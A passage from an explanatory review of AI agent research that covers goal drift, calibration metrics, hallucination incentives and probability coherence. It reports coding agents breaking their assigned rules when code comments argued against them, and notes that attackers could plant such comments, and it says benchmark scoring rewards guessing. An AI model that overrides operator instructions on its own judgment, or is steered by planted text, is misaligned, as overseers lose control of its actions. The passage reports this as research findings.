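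The drift score compared the agent with the same model in a run without pressure. If the model put 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku over 30 trading quarters. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

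In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

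To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents imitate their own earlier behaviour, though few of the correlations were statistically significant. One would expect imitation from a system that first learned to continue text, because after 60 purchases made for profit, another one is a likely continuation.

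Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the fund's holdings in each quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − O) / T

Here A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, O is the money in stocks that oppose it, and T is the total budget. A fund with 70 million in the right stocks, 20 million in the wrong ones and 10 million in cash scores 0.25. Over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit, the scores of all the newer models stayed close to zero.

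The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift and made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to get the fund back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. GPT-5 mini needed a prompt making clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held, so some apparent drift may be misunderstanding. All the takeovers started from one run by GPT-4o mini, and another history might have given different results. In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered after a similar takeover.

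An agent can also hold on to a goal for too long. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The other models, including the reasoning version of Claude, mostly switched to the new goal.

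Real projects can run far longer than these simulations. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to how much of its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) the model had filled.

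Harnesses often shorten the history of a long task by summarising it, and a summary may leave out a safety rule that hasn't come up recently. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes failures like this, where the goal is missing from the later text, from failures where the goal is still there but the agent loses track of what it refers to. Repeating the rule "stop the machine when the light is on" would help a factory agent that had forgotten it, but not one that remembered it and applied it to the wrong machine.

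### When the goal opposes the model's values

In the investment firm, the earlier agents drifted more when told to pursue profit than when told to cut emissions. The agents' own values may have caused this, but Arike and colleagues could not rule out that differences in how persuasive the messages were caused it instead.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied this question in programming in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each worked through 12 tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule was to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule, and the researchers also ran the experiment with both reversed.

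At first, GPT-5 mini followed the rule to skip the check, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. It rarely broke the reverse rule, which required the check. It also followed a rule to export users' personal data without comments objecting on privacy grounds, but almost always broke it with them. Haiku usually followed its rules without such comments, but with them it broke rules on privacy and on storing passwords in code. Grok, by contrast, broke a rule protecting privacy in response to comments about the usefulness of the data.

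Some of these violations may have been good judgement. According to one comment, auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law, and a careful engineer who read that would at least stop and ask. But anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment, and the agents had no way to check whether it was true. An attacker who knows what a model values could write a false comment that appeals to those values and leads the model to violate its instructions.

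### Personas, languages and long conversations

The preferences a model learns in training would be little help in predicting its behaviour if they changed with every role it played. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models two questionnaires designed for people. One measured basic beliefs, such as whether the world is safe. The other had 42 questions on topics such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life.

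Telling a model "You are an AI agent" or "You are a philosopher" had no clear effect on its basic beliefs, and telling it that it was a tax accountant had only a small effect. Its answers about morality and human nature changed more, especially when the prompt described an accountant who helps clients evade taxes. A longer prompt about mindfulness and compassion changed more than half of the positions on the second questionnaire.

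A model playing a tax evader may be answering in character, so these changes don't show that it has new values. Conversations are a better test because they don't assign a role. The researchers let six of the models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages and then gave them the questionnaires again. Their answers shifted consistently, and they also responded safely to harmful requests more often, so the conversations had changed their behaviour as well as their answers. The experiment did not include the two most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

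Language has a smaller effect, at least on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's broad ranking of outcomes survived translation into six languages. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) asked eight models for advice on 600 questions about personal relationships. The models recommended confronting the other person 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% in other languages. The figure was 32.3% when the prompt told them to answer as a native speaker of another language.

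Confronting a relative may be good advice in one culture and bad in another, so it isn't always a fault when a model's advice differs between languages. But the advice also changed with how the developer set up the language, so two people with the same problem and native language could get different recommendations from the same model.

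## Do models know how likely they are to be right?

An agent with stable preferences can still make bad choices if it trusts its answers too much. The factory agent did this when it ignored the warning light and kept running a machine it should have inspected.

Researchers measure how far a model's confidence can be trusted by asking it questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. On short questions, the best models tested in 2026 did about as well as the one person who took the same test. Many other models were overconfident, especially on hard questions.

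### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a model answers ten questions, says it is 90% confident each time, and gets seven right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to answers with different levels of confidence. Researchers sort the answers into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 80% and 90%, and average the gaps:

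ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The model above has an ECE of 0.20. If it had assigned 70% confidence to each answer, its ECE would have been zero.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result z (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Each answer is scored separately, and lower is better. At 90% confidence, each of the seven right answers scores 0.01 and each of the three wrong ones 0.81, for an average of 0.25. At 70%, the scores are 0.09 and 0.49, and the average is 0.21.

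No other number would have done better than 70%. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = p, so the model gets the best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help, like the factory agent that gave a probability of 5% every morning. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives 70% confidence on each, its ECE is zero, but a user can't tell which answers to check. Suppose a second model also gets 70 right, but gives 90% confidence on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.15 instead of 0.21, and a user can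 check the 40 low-confidence answers first.

Researchers call this ability discrimination. They usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model whose confidence is always 70% scores 0.5, and the other scores 0.79.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, a model's probability for the token "B" can serve as its confidence in B. This works less well for free-form answers, because the model splits its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington". It also fails when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once the reasoning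 has concluded "the answer should be C", the probability of C as the next token is very high, however poor the reasoning was. Many developers also don't let outsiders see these probabilities.

Anyone can instead ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often the answers agree. This takes ten times as much compute, and a model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets the same count as one that gives the same right answer ten times.

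The third way is to ask the model how confident it is. Verbalised confidence requires only one answer and works with any model, but the model may only be imitating the way people talk about confidence. Like people, models tend to give round numbers. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91.4% of the confidence levels from models without a reasoning mode were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

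*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared these signals in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence was near the maximum for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while the spread of its first-token probabilities scored 0.701. Repeated sampling scored 0.999, but this figure is misleading because Cacioli counted how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key. It mainly shows that the model gets most trivia questions right every time or wrong every time.

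Stated confidence isn't always the worst of the three. Michael and colleagues found that it was slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, but the models had written out their reasoning first, which would have distorted the token probabilities.

### What post-training did to token probabilities

In 2022, the evidence was encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The question format also mattered a lot, as replacing the last option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and worse calibrated because they seldom chose it.

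The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true or false. When the prompt contained examples, the answers that the largest models rated as more likely true than false were right far more often than their answers overall.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and much less so after post-training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the same loss of calibration across different models and methods of training on people's preferences.

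One likely reason is that pre-training and post-training reward different things. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is B 70% of the time in the training text. In pre-training, a model minimises its error by giving B a probability of 70%. If post-training then rewards it for right answers, it earns the most reward by always choosing B, so the probability of B moves towards 100%. The model may have lost no information, but its token probabilities now reflect which answer it will give rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

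Kadavath and colleagues had already found some support for this in a model trained to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked far too extreme, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three tests. Temperature is the number that a model's token scores are divided by before they are converted to probabilities, so raising it makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 99% into 86%. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option the model favours, so post-training must have left much of the underlying information in place. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

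Adjusting the temperature doesn't help with stated confidence in the same way. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound sure, training on their preferences may make a model's stated confidence too high.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where they solved 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

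Psychologists have long known of this "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that always gives 80% confidence is overconfident on a test where it gets half the questions right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. The overall figure of nine points therefore depends on which tests the researchers chose, and harder tests would have produced a larger figure.

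The LifeEval test varies the difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model has to guess the age at which the person will die and estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability. The models' average estimate was too high for a one-year margin (34.2%, when the actual probability was 9.6%) and too low for a 20-year margin (80.5%, when it was 92.0%).

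Reasoning models did much better than the others:

| Results on LifeEval | Average stated confidence | Average chance of being right | ECE | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

The chat models guessed ages almost as well as the reasoning models, so the main difference was in how well they judged their guesses. Some of the models may have seen the life tables in training. Several of the chat models were also smaller or older than the reasoning models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

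GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison because developers can change how much it reasons without changing the model. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Raising the effort from low to standard improved the score, but raising it further made no clear difference.

### The comparison with a human tester

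*Confidence Bench* consists of 200 multiple-choice questions that the first author wrote by hand and has kept private, so no model can have seen them in training. A quarter are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. A quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest have answers that are nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

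Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer. One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute per question. The table shows the volunteer and six of the models that never refused to answer. The last column, p(1 − p), is the Brier score each would have got by always giving p, its share of right answers, as the probability.

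| | Right answers | Brier score | Score for always stating the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

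I would call this a tie between the top two models and the one human tester. The models' Brier scores were better by only 0.002, which is less than their own scores varied between runs. The models also got more questions right, which improves the Brier score even if a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Comparing each score with the last column shows that the human gained the most from knowing which answers to doubt. The human also had the lowest ECE, 0.053, against 0.069 for Opus 4.6.

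ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a score of 0.1875, which someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would expect to get. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. But this is an odd standard, since a model that was right 60% of the time and always said 60% would score 0.24 and fail it too. Judged against its own hit rate, Opus 4.1 passes and Sonnet 4 does not.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test and by far the worst. Nearly all its confidence levels were either about 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about physical situations and words in books. Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were more often right when it was more confident.

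On the unknowable questions, the best models mostly put their chance of being right at 25% but were right more often than that, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. These questions may make the test a little too easy, because a model can immediately recognise that it can't know the colour of a kiosk. In ordinary work, the questions a model will get wrong often look just like the ones it will get right.

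### Why a model guesses instead of saying "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper explains such plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, in two stages.

The first explanation concerns pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pre-trained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. When someone asks about a missing birthday, the model still gives a date, because that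 is how such text usually continues.

The general proof compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model's probabilities can be used to sort them, since valid statements should get more probability than errors. The paper proves that a calibrated model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in this sorting. So if a model's probabilities don't separate true birthdays from false ones, it will produce false ones.

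Such errors aren't inevitable after post-training, because a model can learn to say "I don't know". The second explanation is that tests discourage this answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers who want high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

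They propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a threshold t, which the instructions state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. At the 75% threshold, a model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6. Because the test states the threshold, the same well-calibrated model can do well at any threshold.

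The argument explains why a model would answer when it is unsure, but not why it would claim to be 95% confident, because a benchmark that counts only right answers doesn't reward stated confidence, whether honest or dishonest. Kalai and colleagues support their case with proofs and a survey of benchmarks rather than by training the same model under two scoring systems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A user can try the idea without training a model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) state the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt and also ask the model for its confidence.

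### How often the newest models decline to answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so a model raises its expected score by answering when it is more than 50% sure.

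Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of its answers right. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate among the large models, at 4%. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best at declining questions it would get wrong. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers at the time.

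In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and had a net score of 43, so it got about 24% wrong and declined the other 9%. It guessed on almost three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. That may still have been sensible under this scoring, because some of its right answers were probably guesses too. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in the closely related Claude Mythos 5.1, which declined less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

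A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can avoid mistakes by declining almost every question, but this is as useless as always stating the average hit rate. An examiner also can't work out a model's calibration from how often it declines, because declining only suggests that its confidence was below some threshold, which may differ between models.

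### What the network knows and what the model says

A model may contain better information about its own accuracy than it reports. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each layer of a model turns the text into a list of thousands of numbers. They had the models answer each question 50 times, then looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that would predict the share of right answers. Researchers call this weighted sum a linear probe, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible lists.

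In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's real hit rate, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. A second probe predicted what confidence the model would state when asked. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this result is what we would expect if the model computed its stated confidence without using its information about accuracy. Because each signal might involve more than one direction, Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random groups.

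They then tested whether the second direction controls the model's stated confidence by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the network's numbers while the model is writing. On mathematics problems, this moved Mistral's average stated confidence from 64.7% to as low as 23.1% or as high as 99.0%. Finally, they used the first probe to estimate the chance of a right answer to each question, and steered the model by the amount needed to make it state roughly that number.

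| ECE on mathematics problems, in percentage points | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

This is a big improvement, but the steered model only repeats the probe's estimate, which a developer could show to the user directly. Training the probe also requires questions with known answers. The experiment does show that the information exists in these models and that a simple formula can extract it. Cacioli found the same in Gemma 3 4B, where probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence on the same questions.

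Miao and Ungar also report that a model's directions for high confidence and high accuracy are less well aligned when it is asked to solve a problem and rate its confidence together. When they asked only for confidence, the two directions were slightly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked for both, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to the reasoning interfering with the confidence, but their prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took their measurements before the model had written anything. Any interference must therefore come from the request to solve the problem, not from any written working.

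These models are small, and the findings may not hold for large ones. The reasoning models in LifeEval achieved a correlation of 0.94, so their stated confidence very likely reflected some of what they knew about their accuracy.

Such a signal is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect how hard the question is for any model rather than what this one knows. Kadavath and colleagues took two models of similar ability but different training text and trained each to predict which questions it could answer. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. So the signal includes some self-knowledge, though it probably reflects mostly general difficulty.

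### Training with a proper scoring rule

Since the Brier score rewards honesty, developers can make it part of the reward in reinforcement learning. A common version is

R = z − (c − z)²

which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score for the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, and the model states exactly that, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by giving a bad answer and admitting that it is bad.

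The method works less well than the formula suggests, because a model learns only from the answers it gives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. They prove that how often a model already states a confidence level limits how strongly training can push it towards or away from that level. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand answers, training will barely strengthen that response, however well it scores.

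Training Qwen3-8B with the reward above lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model learned to shift the few confidence scores it used most closer to its average accuracy, but it got no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

To fix this, they add a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set a target confidence for each answer, halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average target across the 50 answers is still 60%. They then pick equal numbers of examples at every confidence level, so that the model also practices giving low confidences such as 30%. The model learns to state its confidence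 from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five versions of reinforcement learning, this stage improved both calibration and discrimination, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Cacioli ran into the same obstacle when training Gemma 3 4B to state confidence levels based on ten samples per question. The planned experiment used only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so almost every example had a target of 95%, and the trained model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli then included the other questions in an unplanned experiment, which he treats as exploratory, and AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model now gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time, and it was right 22.3% of the time when it gave 5% and 77.1% of the time when it gave 95%. Training had improved its discrimination without making it well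 calibrated, and its accuracy on trivia had dropped by 7.5 points.

### New subjects

A confidence level learned in one subject may be wrong in another, because the model's accuracy may differ. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model on trivia questions to predict whether it would answer correctly, and tested it on other tasks. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a story. The predicted probabilities were often far off, and usually too low.

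Training on all four kinds of task solved the problem for those four. On school mathematics, which was still missing from the training, the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The broader training made it better at ranking its mathematics answers by how likely they were to be right, with the AUROC rising from 0.62 to 0.75, but its confidence estimates were still unreliable.

That was in 2022, but models trained for calibration still have trouble with unfamiliar questions. Cacioli's second model, trained on trivia, had an AUROC of only 0.616 on a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Even within one subject, a model's confidence can fall much less than its success rate when the questions get harder. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the Brier reward alone, its success rate was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one,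 but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Forecasts of future events

Questions about the future make a good test because nobody has written down the answers. In 2023, GPT-4 did poorly on them. A comment on the forum post *Are language models good at making predictions* quotes research from that year in which GPT-4's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for human forecasters. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. According to another comment, GPT-4's forecasts clustered around 60%, so it rarely gave a confident forecast either way.

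GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current models. But two difficulties apply to any such test. To save time, researchers often ask about events that happened after a model's official training cutoff, but according to the same discussion, some later information may have got into the training anyway. A test also needs many events. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 90% chance, 16 or fewer will happen about 13% of the time, so a result of 16 isn't strong evidence of overconfidence.

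### An agent's chance of finishing a task

Before an agent starts a long task, its user would like to know how likely it is to succeed. The experiments in which a model predicts whether it will answer a question correctly test this for a task of one step. On longer tasks, small errors in confidence compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent has a 97% chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of succeeding is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If it believes its chance at each step is 99%, it will predict about 82%, which is 27 percentage points too high.

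Real tasks are more complicated than this, because an agent can notice and correct its mistakes, and one early misunderstanding can spoil every later step. Still, if the hard-easy effect carries over from questions to tasks, agents will be most overconfident about the long and difficult tasks where a warning would be most useful.

Checking by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, since the agent has to do a day's work ten times. A test that needs less compute is to ask the agent for its chance of success at the start and at several later points, then calculate a Brier score for each point. If the agent understands its situation, the later scores should be better, because it has seen which steps worked. The examiner should check the result in the environment rather than rely on the agent's report, and should use the same harness throughout, since the harness affects the agent's chance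 of success.

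## Do a model's probabilities fit together and guide its decisions?

A model can be calibrated on every kind of question and still give probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose the factory agent answers "will there be a fault?" with the overall rate, 5%, every morning. When asked "is the light on, and will there be a fault?", it checks the light and answers 20% if it is on and 0% if it is off. Over the 1,000 mornings, both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But whenever the light is on, the agent rates "light on and a fault" as four times as likely as "a fault", even though the first can't happen without the second.

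The agent should stop the machine when the chance of a fault is above 10%, so its action now depends on which question its harness sends. An agent needs probabilities that agree with one another and decisions that follow from them. In tests of both, a model's "belief" is a number that predicts the model's answers and actions, and the term implies nothing about inner experience.

### Asking related questions separately

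Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as cold and rainy weather. They asked about each event and about combinations of the two, then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero. One example is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers deviated from zero in the same way as people's do. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs came out close to zero, while sums with more plus signs came out too high. The deviations were smaller for larger models.

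Zhu and Griffiths suggest that each answer is a compromise between the evidence and a starting guess of 50%. Suppose a model answers 0.8p + 0.1 when its evidence supports a probability of p. If the three probabilities above should be 30%, 20% and 50%, it answers 34%, 26% and 50%, and the sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of 0. Each answer includes an extra 0.1, and these extras cancel only when the sum adds as many answers as it subtracts. The most obvious check, whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%, would not reveal the problem, because 30% and 70% become 34% and 66%.

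Those models are long out of date, but a similar pattern appeared in a newer one. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items with three possible labels each. For instance, a sentence might follow from a text, contradict it or do neither. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation missed 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 114%, as one would expect if it pulled its answers towards 50%. (This can't be the whole explanation, because Jev's answers to questions containing "not" were about right on average, when they should have been too low.)

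Li and colleagues gave the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off. The sum of its token probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by 29.3 points on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs both probabilities were below 50%. When they told the model to write its probabilities down, the average difference fell to 12.2 points, and the usual error was to accept both statements. So part of the incoherence comes from how researchers read a model's answer.

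Models do better on well-known rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. In English, they rated a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts at most 10% of the time, and three of them never did. But they got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of comparisons about doses and their effects. Psychology textbooks often discuss the first mistake, so the models may have learned to recognise that kind of question.

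Models are also more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and an older Qwen model about future events. When each question came in a new chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the cases. When the related questions came in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in 3 of the 30 cases and Gemma in one. A harness could therefore remove much of the incoherence by keeping a list of the agent's current probabilities and showing it to the agent before each new question. This wouldn't make the probabilities more accurate, since the agent might make its later answers consistent with a bad first one.

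### When the model has to infer a hidden fact

The best recent models are close to coherent even in separate conversations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Here z is a fact that the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. Suppose that, after reading the source's record, the model assigns a 60% chance that the source is careful. It also assigns the source's latest claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if the source is careless. It should then assign the claim a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%.

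Potash asked for each of these numbers separately and compared the model's direct answer with the calculated one. He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a direct answer of 80% when the calculated one is 74% is a gap of 0.34. He also asked some questions in three wordings. Averaging the answers would shrink a gap that is 0.3 with one wording and −0.3 with another, but not a gap that is 0.3 with all three.

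| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The first two models' answers were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from unstable answers, while Gemini's judgments did conflict. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors, so it exceeds the average gap for DeepSeek, which was nearly exact on most items and far off on a few. With only 90 items, some of these figures are rough; for example, Opus's persistent gap could be as high as 0.14.

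When a question was a plain calculation with every number stated, no model's average gap was above 0.055. But DeepSeek still made persistent errors on some questions that gave every number. The gaps were largest when the evidence was described in words and the claim had several linked parts. Haiku's average gap on those questions was 0.80. Longer reasoning didn't explain which models did well, since GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek used 16,900.

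A large gap is a useful warning that a model's direct answer may be inaccurate, because a user can calculate the gap without knowing the right answer. When the gap was above 0.5, the error in the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. A model with no gap may still be wrong.

### The distance to coherence

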